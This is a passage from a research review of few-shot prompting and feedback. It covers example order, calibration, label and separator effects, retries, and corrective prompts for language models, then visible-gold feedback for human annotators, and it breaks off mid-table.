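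Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. One order that gave 88.7% accuracy on a GPT-2 model gave 51.6% on the next smaller one. The rankings of the 24 orders on the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05, so a developer couldn't have used the smaller model to find a good order for the larger one. Greater size reduced the variation between orders on some tasks. The largest GPT-3 had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on film reviews, but 7.3 points on telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Adding examples raised accuracy but didn't remove the variation.

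Zhao and colleagues traced much of the instability to three biases. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the examples, labels that came near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in ordinary text. When the examples were three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. In a balanced test with 14 topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

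Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the bias and divides it out. The tester replaces the test item with a meaningless one such as "N/A" and records the probability of each label. With one pair of film reviews as examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive and a 38.2% probability of being negative. If a real review gets 60% positive and 40% negative, dividing each by the figure for "N/A" gives 0.97 for positive and 1.05 for negative, so the corrected answer is negative.

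With four examples per prompt, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%. On film reviews with eight examples, the model already scored 95.6% without calibration, and calibration changed almost nothing. With one film-review prompt, raising the probability required to label a review "positive" from 50% to 68% was enough to reach 94% accuracy. The model could tell positive reviews from negative ones, but the examples had pushed its probabilities toward "positive".

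When Lu and colleagues applied calibration to a GPT-2 model, accuracy rose a lot but still varied widely with the order of the examples. They proposed choosing the order instead. The model generates some inputs, and the tester prefers orders under which the model's labels for those inputs are spread evenly. This improved accuracy by a relative 13% over 11 tasks. Both methods treat an even spread of labels as neutral, which is reasonable for a balanced test but could mislead an office where nine-tenths of the mail is complaints. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes a later variant of calibration that estimates the bias with random words from the task's texts instead of "N/A".

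Models newer than GPT-3 are still sensitive to the order of examples. *Order Matters* (2025) compares the effect of changing the order with that of choosing different examples, and again concludes that orders that work everywhere are hard to find. But very long prompts may reduce this sensitivity. A 2024 study by Bertsch and colleagues found that models given hundreds of examples at once become much less sensitive to their order.

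### Random and reversed labels

If examples helped mainly by teaching a rule, examples with wrong labels should not help. Min and colleagues tested this with six models of 0.8 to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They count twelve models because they used each one in two ways, and they tested the two largest on only six of the datasets. Each prompt contained 16 examples, with either correct labels or labels drawn at random from the permitted set.

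Putting random labels on the examples lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and the prompts still did clearly better than prompts with no examples. This is less surprising in a task with two labels, where half of the random ones are correct by chance. But even examples with only wrong labels usually kept most of the benefit.

Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the input. When the examples no longer paired inputs with labels, scores were about the same as with no examples, or worse. Under the Bayesian account, the inputs and the set of labels can identify a familiar task even when many of the pairings are false.

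Min and colleagues say that whether this counts as learning depends on the definition. Their results suggest that the models didn't learn new tasks from the prompt, in the sense of picking up the rule in the examples. But the models did adapt to the inputs, the labels and the format, which counts as learning under a broader definition.

There are some large exceptions to these averages. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored nearly 14 points lower with random labels on a set of financial phrases, and nearly 10 points lower in classification when every label was wrong. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examines the experiments and reports that models are insensitive to labels in some settings but not in others.

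Reversing the labels is a sharper test because the examples then contradict what the model already knows. The tester swaps "positive" and "negative" in the examples but scores the answers against the true labels. A capable model that follows the reversed rule perfectly scores 0%, while one that ignores it keeps its usual score. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that larger models were better at overriding what they already knew. GPT-3 models' scores fell to chance but not below it, so the examples disrupted their answers without getting them to follow the reversed rule. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that task learning emerges with model size.

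Training a model to follow instructions can weaken its ability to learn a rule from examples in the prompt. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes a way to partly reverse this by training the model on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so that it has to infer the rule from the examples. On some datasets, models trained this way could follow reversed labels that ordinary instruction-tuned models could not.

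More recent evidence on small models is weaker than it looks. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models never learn a reversed rule, citing an override rate of exactly zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible with only two labels, so it would be zero however the models answered. On two sets of film reviews, 51.6% and 52.6% of answers matched the reversed labels. Random guessing would give 50%, so the models were following neither the new rule nor the old one.

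### The character between the examples

The office put each example on a new line, but it could have separated them with a "#" or a semicolon instead. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 such characters with the same questions and examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The standard deviations across characters were 4 to 6 points, so a few very good or bad characters account for much of these gaps.

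A larger model's scores did not always vary less. Llama-3.1-70B had a gap of 16 points on MMLU but 40 points on a test of common sense, where the 8-billion-parameter version had a gap of 29. By contrast, three of the four open models varied by less than 6 points on ARC-Challenge.

The proof by Xie and colleagues may help explain why a separator might matter. It assumes that the separator doesn't suggest one concept more than another and doesn't look like part of an example. A question mark between two quiz questions arguably violates both assumptions.

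Part of the effect may still come from scoring. Su and colleagues scored the open models by log-likelihood, the method that Hua and colleagues criticised, and didn't check the results with a judge model. They had to score GPT-4o on its written replies, and the usual rule for extracting answers didn't work on these, so they wrote a new one. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?", an even larger gap, but it scored at least 61% with 28 of the 30 characters. The new rule may have missed correct answers in the replies to "?".

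In the detailed MMLU results, the choice of separator determined whether Qwen or Gemma came first among the three smaller models. Qwen led with 25 of the characters and Gemma with the other five, which included the line break. Because the line break is the usual choice, a conventional test would have ranked Gemma first. Llama-3.1-8B never came first when all three models had the same separator. The study's most quoted claim, that a change of separator can put any model in the lead, therefore holds for Llama only if its rivals get a worse character than it does.

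As a remedy, Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt that names the separator. This raised average accuracy on all three tests for the three models they tried it on, but it did much less for the gap between the best and worst character:

| MMLU | Average, separator not named | Average, separator named | Gap, not named | Gap, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8% | 42.7% | 18.3 points | 17.5 points |
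| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7% | 76.5% | 16.1 points | 16.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% | 63.9% | 23.5 points | 15.7 points |

On the test of common sense, naming the separator in the prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's average from 29.9% to 57.8%, but the gap between its scores with different separators widened from 29 to 46 points. The line naming the separator is worth adding, but a model's score still depends on which separator is used.

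The researchers also recommend line breaks or exclamation marks as separators. These worked well for the open models, but on GPT-4o both scored below the average of the 30 characters. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on text with randomly varied separators didn't help, but there was little to improve, since the same model varied by only about 1 point on MMLU after ordinary fine-tuning. That small variation deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because it suggests that a large sensitivity to separators isn't inevitable.

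### Whether examples still help newer models

Strong models now gain little from solved examples. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compares text classification using prompts with no examples and prompts with four. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 typically gained 1 to 3% in relative terms, and a little under 4% on sarcasm and another subjective task. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, often gained more than 10%, but it lost 4.27% on one dataset, where it had to sort questions by type.

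The effect of examples also depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. On news topics, four examples raised Qwen3-8B's score by 7.75 points when it answered directly, from about 78 to 86. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it scored about 84 without examples and gained only 1 point with them. Reasoning and examples seem to have helped in much the same way, perhaps by making clear what the categories mean. If that holds more widely, models trained to reason at length before every answer should gain little from examples on familiar tasks, but one model on one dataset is weak evidence for this.

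*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested worked examples that include the steps of a solution on reasoning problems. Eight examples mostly did no better than none, whichever of several methods was used to choose them, and changing the number rarely helped. The paper concludes that for strong models such examples mainly set the output format. *Diverse Prompts* (2025) searched automatically for good prompts and found that prompts with examples did better on some tasks that depend on context or pattern recognition, while prompts without examples did better on others.

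A single example can do harm by biasing a model's answers. When Zhao and colleagues added one example to the prompt, GPT-3's 2.7-billion-parameter version dropped from 36.0% to 25.9% on the test with 14 topics, often just repeating the example's label. Examples can also do harm by making the prompt less like the text a model learned from. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025), small models trained on an artificial reasoning task got worse with more than one example. The decline disappeared when the test problems were close in length to the training ones, which supports this explanation.

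Including examples in a test can change whether a new method appears to work. *LogicDiff* (2026) describes a method for guiding a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Without examples, the method raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 22.0% to 60.7%. With eight worked examples, the unaided model reached 70.0%, and the method added nothing. The tests with examples also allowed 512 tokens instead of 256, so the extra space may explain some of the unaided model's 48-point rise.

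## Showing a model its own errors

With both the transport office's error record and its second attempt, the model receives feedback that it got something wrong. After reading the error record, it labels a new message, whereas on the second attempt it labels the same message again. A higher score on second attempts may only mean that the feedback gave away part of the answer, so a higher score on new messages is better evidence that the model learned something from its errors.

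### What a retry gives away

On questions with four options, a blind guesser who crosses out each wrong answer solves 25% at the first attempt, 50% by the second and 75% by the third. In general, if a test has n options per question and a model gets a share a right at first, then blind guessing among the remaining options brings the share solved within m attempts to

a + (1 − a)(m − 1) / (n − 1)

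| Attempts allowed | Blind guesser who crosses out options | Blind guesser who forgets earlier guesses | Model with 60% at first, then blind guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 44% | 73% |
| 3 | 75% | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 68% | 100% |

A model could therefore rise from 60% to 87% in three attempts without understanding anything better. In terms of information theory, identifying the right answer among four equally likely options takes 2 bits, and being told whether a blind guess is right supplies 0.8 bits on average.

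When a question has no answer options, learning that one answer is wrong rules out few possibilities, but repeated attempts still help. If a model has a chance q of solving a problem on each independent try, and the test stops at the first success, the chance of success within m tries is 1 − (1 − q)^m. A 10% chance per try becomes 65% over ten tries. People who get several attempts at a puzzle, as in human tests on the coloured grids of ARC, benefit in the same way. Because the test stops at the first success, the model is never asked to reconsider a right answer, so its cumulative score cannot fall.

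### Wrong answers that survive the feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with feedback that was about as good as it could be without stating the answer. When a model (the solver) got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, using the correct answer and, when the task included one, a worked solution. Software replaced the correct answer with "[masked]" wherever the feedback revealed it. The solver then saw the question again, with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them, for up to ten rounds. The solvers were three large Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without extended thinking). The nine tasks ranged from trivia to competition mathematics.

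Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target accuracy, which Jiang and colleagues define as the score of an ideal model that makes full use of all the feedback. Even the best models ended 15 to 25% below the target on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA. The paper defines the target only in words, so the exact size of these gaps is somewhat uncertain.

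Explanations helped more than only telling the model that its answer was wrong. With explanations, Llama-4-Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points higher than with that feedback alone. On GPQA it scored 96.5%, 10.6 points higher.

GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that never repeated a wrong answer would get every question right by the fourth attempt. Maverick, told only whether each answer was correct, finished at about 86%, below the 94% expected from ten random guesses with no memory of earlier ones. It must often have repeated answers it had already been told were wrong. Jiang and colleagues did find that models tended to stick to one or two options over many rounds.

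One possible reason was that Jiang and colleagues ran the Llama models at temperature 0, a setting that always picks the most probable next piece of text. Raising the temperature a little each round made the answers more varied but barely improved the scores. They then drew 25 answers per round, threw out any that the solver had already tried, and picked one of the rest at random. This worked better, including on multiple-choice tests, though scores still fell short of the target. If all 25 answers were repeats, the software reused an old one. This presumably happened on some four-option questions that stayed unsolved after ten rounds, because trying a new option each round would have found the right answer by the fourth.

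OpenAI's o4-mini sorted the errors that the two Claude solvers still made at the end. Depending on the task and solver, it attributed 63 to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was sound but the solver failed to use it. Two people checked a sample of 50 errors from each task and agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels.

"Resistance" suggests stubbornness, but some of the failures look more like inability. One task was to multiply five-digit numbers in base 16. The feedback left the partial products visible and hid only the final sum, yet no solver exceeded 20% after ten rounds. A model that can't add reliably in base 16 would fail here however willing it was to change its answer. (The target accuracy for this task was lower too, because the feedback model also struggled with base 16.)

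In another case, a solver may have had a good reason to resist feedback. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama-4-Scout answered wheat, and it repeated that answer after feedback that hinted at a different crop without naming it. Many histories begin this revolution, also called the Green Revolution, with Norman Borlaug's wheat, so the answer key is doubtful. A test-taker who only wanted the point would still have changed the answer.

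Jiang and colleagues tested possible causes and ruled most of them out. A solver's confidence in its first answer, measured by the average probability of its tokens, didn't predict how much it would improve. Neither did the popularity of the people and places in a trivia question, measured by Wikipedia page views. The three Llama models also failed on different questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of them failed to solve, only two went unsolved by all three, so a fixed set of bad or impossible questions is unlikely to explain the results.

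### How much of the gain comes from the feedback

An experiment on retries needs a baseline with the same number of attempts and no feedback. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) included one. Eight models, among them GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had 20 rounds on each question and could see all their earlier answers. They received either no feedback or one of three kinds: a critique by a language model (usually the model itself), the results of running their code on public test cases, or a verdict of right or wrong.

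| Average of the models' best rounds | No feedback | Own critique | Verdict (code: test results) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 77.8% | 82.2% | 89.1% |
| OmniMath | 65.2% | 67.5% | 79.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 80.0% | 81.0% | 99.5% |
| LiveBench (code) | 60.2% | 69.9% | 75.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 72.6% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| EvaLearn | 44.9% | 51.7% | 57.1% |

The 99.5% on GPQA Diamond is almost no evidence of scientific knowledge, since a model could reach 100% by the fourth of the 20 rounds just by crossing out options. Tu and colleagues treat the verdict column as an upper bound, because someone who already has a verified answer seldom needs the model's. The column for the model's own critiques is more useful, because those critiques add no outside information about the answer. The gain there over an equal number of rounds without feedback was between 1 and 10 points. Test results on code fall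 somewhere between the two, since a program can pass the public tests and still be wrong.

Each of these scores is the best of 20 rounds, which raises the scores in every column. Suppose a model always solves 15 of the 30 AIME problems, never solves 5, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 10. Its average score is 67%, but its best score in 20 independent rounds would be about 76%. The rounds here aren't independent, because the model sees its earlier answers, so the actual increase may be smaller. The no-feedback column is the right baseline because its scores are also the best of 20 rounds. Comparing against a model's ordinary one-attempt score would make the feedback look more effective than it was.

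Tu and colleagues also ran a false-feedback control on two of the models, giving the same verdict after every answer whether or not that verdict was true.

| Best of 20 rounds | GPT-5 mini, AIME | o4-mini, AIME | GPT-5 mini, GPQA | o4-mini, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own critique | 93.3% | 91.1% | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| Always "correct" | 90.0% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 75.8% |
| Always "incorrect" | 91.7% | 83.3% | 79.3% | 72.7% |

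GPT-5 mini did nearly as well when it was always told "incorrect", regardless of its answer, as when it received its own critiques. The gap on AIME was 1.6 points, about half a problem. Most of the benefit of its critiques could therefore have come from the extra rounds and being prompted to check its work. o4-mini scored 6 to 8 points lower with the constant "incorrect" than with its own critiques, so either the critiques had useful content or the false verdicts lowered its score. The control doesn't include a no-feedback condition for these two models, which would have separated the two explanations.

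To find out why answers improved, Tu and colleagues collected 6,630 cases in which one of five OpenAI models went from a wrong answer to a right one. They used GPT-5 to classify the cause of each improvement from the pair of answers. GPT-5 attributed 47.7% of the improvements to the feedback, and the rest to the answering model's own reflection, renewed attention to the instructions, and chance or unknown reasons. In coding tasks, it attributed 30% to renewed attention to the instructions, which often concern the format of the output.

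The 47.7% is based on GPT-5's reading of the texts. If a critique mentions an error and the next answer fixes it, GPT-5 will credit the feedback, but the model might have fixed the same error on another try without it. The figure also leaves out cases in which feedback turned a right answer into a wrong one. Two people checked 100 of the labels, and GPT-5 agreed with their majority verdict on 76%. The paper reports a kappa of 0.77, but the sample had 25 cases from each of the four categories, so chance agreement is 25% and kappa should be (0.76 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.68. That is still decent agreement about how the texts read, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the feedback. The comparison with the no-feedback column is better evidence of that.

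How much a critique helps depends on which model wrote it. GPT-5 mini reached 94.4% on one set of problems with critiques from GPT-5 and 93.0% with true verdicts. On the harder OmniMath problems, GPT-5 reached 74.5% with critiques from GPT-5 mini and 82.8% with true verdicts. BrowseComp-Plus questions require facts from a document collection, and a model that lacks those facts can't supply them by criticising itself. On that benchmark, most models scored lower with their own critiques than with no feedback.

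Stronger models also made better use of their critiques. Tu and colleagues divided each model's gain by the room it had left for improvement, (best − first) / (1 − first), and correlated this with the first score. The average correlation was 0.50, a rough figure because there were only eight models per benchmark. Chance errors in the first score don't explain the positive correlation, because an unluckily low first score makes the gain look larger, which would push the correlation down.

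### Earlier errors beside a new question

The most direct test of giving a model a record of its errors is Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's *Corrective In-Context Learning* (2025). They expected a model to classify texts better if its prompt showed its earlier mistakes. Their procedure has three steps.

First, the model labels the test item in the ordinary few-shot way, with eight solved examples in the prompt. Second, it labels each of those eight examples in turn, with the other seven as its solved examples. This shows which of the eight it gets wrong. Third, the researchers build a new prompt that gives, for every example, the text, the model's label and the correct label. The test item comes last, with the model's first label for it, and the model has to supply the correct one. For the transport office, a shortened version would look like this:

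> Message: No heating on the 7:40 again, is this normal?
> Predicted label: question
> Correct label: complaint
>
> Message: Do dogs need a ticket on the 14?
> Predicted label: question
> Correct label: question
>
> Message: The lift at Mill Street has been out since Monday. When will it be back?
> Predicted label: question
> Correct label:

They ran this on 17 datasets, including film reviews, news topics and hate speech, with four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and GPT-J). They varied how many of the eight examples were corrections, from none to all, and repeated each set-up with five random seeds. The baseline was ordinary few-shot prompting with the same proportions of hard examples, so both methods had equal numbers of labelled examples. They measured macro-F1, which gives rare and common labels equal weight and is close to accuracy when the labels are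 balanced.

Showing the model its errors didn't help. With no corrections among the examples, the two methods scored the same because the model only had to copy its first label. When at least 25% of the examples (two of the eight) were corrections, the corrective prompt did significantly worse, and the gap grew with each additional correction.

The loss at 25% was small, however. Averaged over the 17 datasets in the detailed results, it was 1.2 points for Mistral, 1.0 for GPT-J, 0.4 for Qwen2.5 and less than 0.1 for Llama-3.1. This condition is also the most realistic of those with corrections. A model that gets 90% of texts right would make about one error in eight randomly chosen examples, and someone would have to pick the examples on purpose to get eight errors out of eight.

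Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also put more of the examples that a model gets wrong into their baseline, an ordinary few-shot prompt that gives only the correct labels. Scores stayed about the same or fell slightly.

### Following the pattern in the corrections

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested Llama-3.1 on a balanced set of customer reviews with two labels. It scored 91.1% with ordinary prompting and 8.0% when all eight examples were corrections. They think the corrections confuse the model about its task, but a confused model would score around 50%. The 8.0% score suggests a more specific effect, because to score that low the model has to reverse nearly all its first answers, most of which were right.

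This is what the prompt showed it to do. In all eight examples, the correct label differed from the predicted one. If a model reverses a share s of its first answers, regardless of whether they were right, and a share a of them were right, its new score is a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s. Solving for s gives a rough estimate of how often Llama-3.1 switched:

| Corrections among the eight examples | Ordinary few-shot score | Score with errors shown | Estimated share of answers reversed |
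|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2% | 93.2% | 0% |
| 25% | 92.0% | 91.8% | under 1% |
| 50% | 93.5% | 83.6% | 11% |
| 75% | 91.1% | 55.7% | 43% |
| 100% | 91.1% | 8.0% | about 100% |

Tasks with more labels support this reading. On news articles with four topics, Llama-3.1's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 13.5% when all the examples were corrections. If the model dropped its first answer every time, it could only be right on the 16.4% of articles it had first got wrong, and it was right on roughly four fifths of these. Guessing at random among the other three topics would have been right on a third. So the model could still tell the topics apart and had a good second choice, but the prompt made it drop its first choice even when that was correct.

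In earlier experiments with reversed labels, small models couldn't follow the reversed rule. Here the rule was easier to follow because the prompt included the first label and the model only had to avoid it.

DBpedia, which has 14 categories, was an exception to the losses. Llama-3.1 gained 4 points over ordinary prompting with 50% corrections and 5 points with 75%, and Qwen2.5 gained 7 points with 50%. Perhaps the models kept confusing the same few categories, so the corrections carried over to new texts. With 100% corrections, the performance of both models collapsed here too.

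The experiment always included the model's first label with the test item, so it didn't test prompts that list old errors and then present a new item, with no first answer for the model to reverse. Most people would write this simpler kind of prompt, and the office's error record works the same way.

A study closer to that set-up also had poor results. In *Exploring LLM-Based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025) simulated the sensors of a heating and cooling system and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano whether something was wrong. After each cycle, the next prompt included the model's earlier predictions with the true labels. Accuracy fell in the early cycles and stayed low in most set-ups. Most of the models kept reporting faults through a long stretch without any, although the labels showed each time that they were wrong. One version of GPT-4o recovered and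 reached 100% accuracy during that stretch, but then missed the next real fault.

That version seems to have predicted whatever had been common in its recent history, much like the GPT-3 models that favoured the most frequent label among their examples. The evidence is thin, though, because Lee and colleagues used only one kind of fault over 20 simulated days and didn't test a prompt with the same labels but without the model's predictions.

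### Lessons in place of raw errors

Other methods put advice drawn from errors in the final prompt, instead of the raw errors. A model first reads a batch of right and wrong answers and writes down what to do differently. LEAP, a method from 2024, does this once before testing starts, comparing right and wrong outputs to derive general principles.

*Smarter by the Moment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a model its errors continuously, as it answers questions one at a time. After each answer, the model gets feedback on whether it was right and stores the result. For each new question, the software looks up similar old ones that the model answered correctly and adds them to the prompt as solved examples. A second model call takes an equal mix of similar right and wrong cases and writes up to five rules, which also go into the prompt. Only the first answer to each question counts,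 so the model is always scored on questions it has had no feedback on.

The baseline used the same retrieved examples without the rules. Across seven models and six benchmarks, the rules raised the score in 29 of 42 comparisons, and the overall difference was statistically significant. Nearly all the advantage came from two kinds of task. The rules raised the score in 18 of 21 comparisons on turning questions into SQL, a language for querying databases, and in 5 of 7 on questions that require facts from several passages. They raised it in only 3 of 7 each on medical diagnosis and Python programming.

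Chang and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of errors each task produces. SQL errors recur in the same few forms, such as joining the wrong tables, so a rule about checking how the tables relate applies to many questions. On Spider, an SQL benchmark, the rules raised Llama-4-Scout's score from 68.3% to 76.9%. The diagnosis task has 49 possible conditions, and each of its rules covered a single disease, such as a rule to consider heart disease when a patient reports chest pain. These rules helped with few later patients, and Llama-4-Scout's score fell from 61.1% to 50.8%.

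Some of the SQL gain may again come from format. Llama-4-Scout scored 38.4% on Spider with instructions alone and 69.5% after revising its own answers with no outside feedback. A jump of that size without new information suggests that many of the first answers were in a form the scorer couldn't use. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 81.0% with instructions alone, gained only 0.2 points from the rules over the examples.

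The model may not need to see its errors. Rules written from right answers alone, or from wrong answers alone, worked about as well as rules written from both. Marking the answers as right or wrong did help, since scores were lower on all six benchmarks when the rule-writing call didn't include this information.

In *LLM-as-RNN*, Lu, Tamo and colleagues (2026) gave models a short text memory and had them rewrite it after each prediction, using a message that named the expected and the actual answer. Rewriting lets the model delete an old mistaken belief, which would stay in a growing list of summaries. The researchers tested ten models on predicting a patient's next diagnosis, the weather and a stock index. On diagnoses, Gemma-3-27B was right 64.3% of the time with the rewritten memory, 49.7% with a growing list of summaries and 44.8% with the full history in the prompt.

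These comparisons give the new method an advantage. Its rewritten memory included feedback on past predictions as well as past observations, while the summaries and the full history, as Lu, Tamo and colleagues describe them, contained only the observations. The gain could come from the rewriting, the feedback or both. Testing a full history with the same error messages added would have separated the two effects. The test was also fairly small. All the diagnosis scores match whole numbers of cases out of 143, so the method's 2.8-point advantage over the summaries on each of the two smallest models comes to four patients.

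Larger models gained more from the rewritten memory. On diagnoses, models with 8 billion parameters or more that have both scores available did 8 to 15 points better with it than with the summaries, compared with about 3 to 5 points for smaller models. On the stock index, the two 1-billion-parameter models had larger errors with the rewritten memory than with the summaries. The smallest models seem unable to write useful notes about their own errors.

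### Why the results differ

Raw corrections lowered scores in text classification, while written rules raised them in SQL. These experiments differ in several ways, each of which could explain part of the conflict.

One possible explanation is the form of the feedback. A raw correction shows that the answer was "question" and should have been "complaint", but not why. The model may infer that reported faults are complaints, that "question" is usually wrong, or that first answers are unreliable. A written rule such as "count any report of a fault as a complaint" makes the last two inferences less likely. This explanation fits the way Llama-3.1 reversed its answers.

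For strong models, however, written lessons may help only slightly more than ordinary examples. Tu and colleagues also tested Dynamic Cheatsheet and Agentic Context Engineering, two methods that collect strategies from earlier problems. Averaged over the six benchmarks, these scored 62.7% and 63.0%, compared with 62.1% for ordinary few-shot prompting. They scored higher than few-shot prompting on both code benchmarks but lower on the hardest mathematics.

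The task matters at least as much as the form of the error record. On medical diagnosis, where the model also had to pick a label from a list, written rules did no better overall than retrieved examples. Correcting a model's mistake on an ambiguous film review does little to help it with the next review. The office's convention about faults, however, is a general rule, so the model will repeat the same mistake until it learns the rule. Error records should help most with conventions like this one, and DBpedia may have been such a case.

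Model size probably matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense worked mainly with models below 10 billion parameters, and a preliminary run with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 gave similar results. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did badly in the fault study. None of these experiments used the strongest models of 2026, and none tested raw errors and written lessons on the same items with models of several sizes.

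### Comparisons that would settle it

The office could separate these explanations by testing several prompts on the same new messages. Each prompt would contain eight old messages with their correct labels, and would differ in which messages they are and what else it says about them:

| Prompt | Which old messages | What accompanies them |
|---|---|---|
| A | Chosen at random | Nothing more |
| B | Ones the model got wrong | Nothing more |
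| C | The same as in B | The model's wrong labels |
| D | The same as in B | The wrong labels and a reason for each correction |
| E | The same as in B | The wrong labels and reasons shuffled between messages |

The difference between A and B measures the effect of picking hard examples. Prompt C adds only the model's errors to B, and D adds the reasons to C. Prompt E is a false-feedback control. If it does as well as D, the gain comes from something other than the content of the reasons, such as a longer prompt or a general hint to be careful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compared versions of A and B and found no benefit from hard examples. Their corrective prompt resembles C but also includes the model's first label for the new item.

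The old messages should have the same mix of correct labels in every prompt. If most of the model's errors are missed complaints, "complaint" will dominate B but not A, and the model may start to answer "complaint" more often. The office should also control for prompt length by checking whether more ordinary examples, using the same number of tokens, would do as well. In one set-up that Chang and colleagues measured, the rules raised the text the model read per question from 585 tokens in one call to 1,676 across two.

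The baseline for retries is the same number of attempts with no verdict, or with "incorrect" after every answer. Testers also need to choose the number of rounds in advance or using other items, because picking the best round afterwards raises the score even when the feedback is useless.

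## Showing human annotators their errors

Unlike models, human annotators remember corrections, may work harder once they know someone is checking, and can quit. A group's accuracy can therefore rise after feedback for reasons largely unrelated to learning the task.

### Ways of correcting an annotator

Requesters, the people or companies who order the labels, often hide gold questions among ordinary items and use the results only to judge the annotators. Researchers call a gold question "visible gold" if the annotator is shown the correct answer after submitting hers. The transport office's error record also shows annotators the correct answers, but after a delay.

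A practice phase gives this feedback on every item before the real work starts. Gygli and Ferrari (2019), in *Efficient Object Annotation via Speaking and Pointing*, trained people to name the objects in photographs aloud, using only the names on a list of 80 or 200. Trainees labelled 80 images. After each one they saw their mistakes and how far they were from two targets, one for finding all the objects and one for avoiding wrong names. They could repeat the training as often as they liked, but had to reach both targets before they could start the real work. (Annotators also practised before setting the human scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two language benchmarks.)

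Expert comments take more work, because someone has to read each answer. *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2012 experiment by Dow and colleagues in which workers wrote product reviews. Comments from an expert improved the workers' later reviews, but workers who assessed their own reviews improved by a similar amount. Doroudi and colleagues suggest this may be because both groups saw similar lists of criteria, in which case the expert's judgement added little.

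Solved examples, like those in a few-shot prompt, show annotators correct answers whether or not they have made an error. Annotators can see from a running accuracy figure how well they are doing on the gold questions, but not what they got wrong, so the figure can motivate them without teaching them a rule.

### Four reasons accuracy can rise

If accuracy on the ordinary messages goes up after the office introduces visible gold, the annotators may have learned a skill, such as spotting a fault report inside a long message. They may have learned the office's definitions, such as the convention about faults, in which case they score higher without reading any better. They may be working harder because they know about the checks. Or the weaker annotators may have left.

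Average accuracy can rise substantially when weak annotators leave. If half the annotators get 70% of messages right and half get 90%, and everyone labels the same number, the average is 80%. If the office keeps only the better half, the average rises to 90%, although nobody has learned anything. If the weaker half stays but slows down, so that the stronger half labels three messages in four, the average rises to 85%.

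Each cause leaves different traces, which the office could look for:

| Cause | What the office would see | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Better first answers to new messages, even after feedback stops | Test the same people later, without feedback |
| Definitions | Gains mainly on messages that the convention covers | Give a comparison group the convention in writing |
| Effort | More time per message, and a decline when the checks stop | Tell a comparison group about the checks but show no answers |
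| Weak annotators leaving | A higher average, with each remaining person at their old level | Compare people with their own earlier scores and count who left |

Random assignment rules out the last cause only if people stay. If the office splits its annotators at random and half of the trained group then quits, those who remain are no longer a random sample and may have been better from the start.

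### Checks during the work

The most detailed experiment on visible gold is in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021). The researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to draw a box around every face in a photograph. The 140 photographs contained between 1 and 14 faces each. The researchers scored each face by dividing the area shared by the worker's box and the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. A face without a box scored zero, so a worker who scored 80% on three faces and missed a fourth would average 60%.

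Each condition had its own pool of workers who had already qualified for box drawing. All workers saw three solved examples in the instructions. After a gold image, they saw their boxes next to the correct ones, with a score for each box and the number of faces they had missed. They couldn't revise their answer, so second attempts didn't inflate the scores.

| Feedback | Average box accuracy |
|---|---|
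| None | 73.7 |
| Gold images at the start only | 75.5 |
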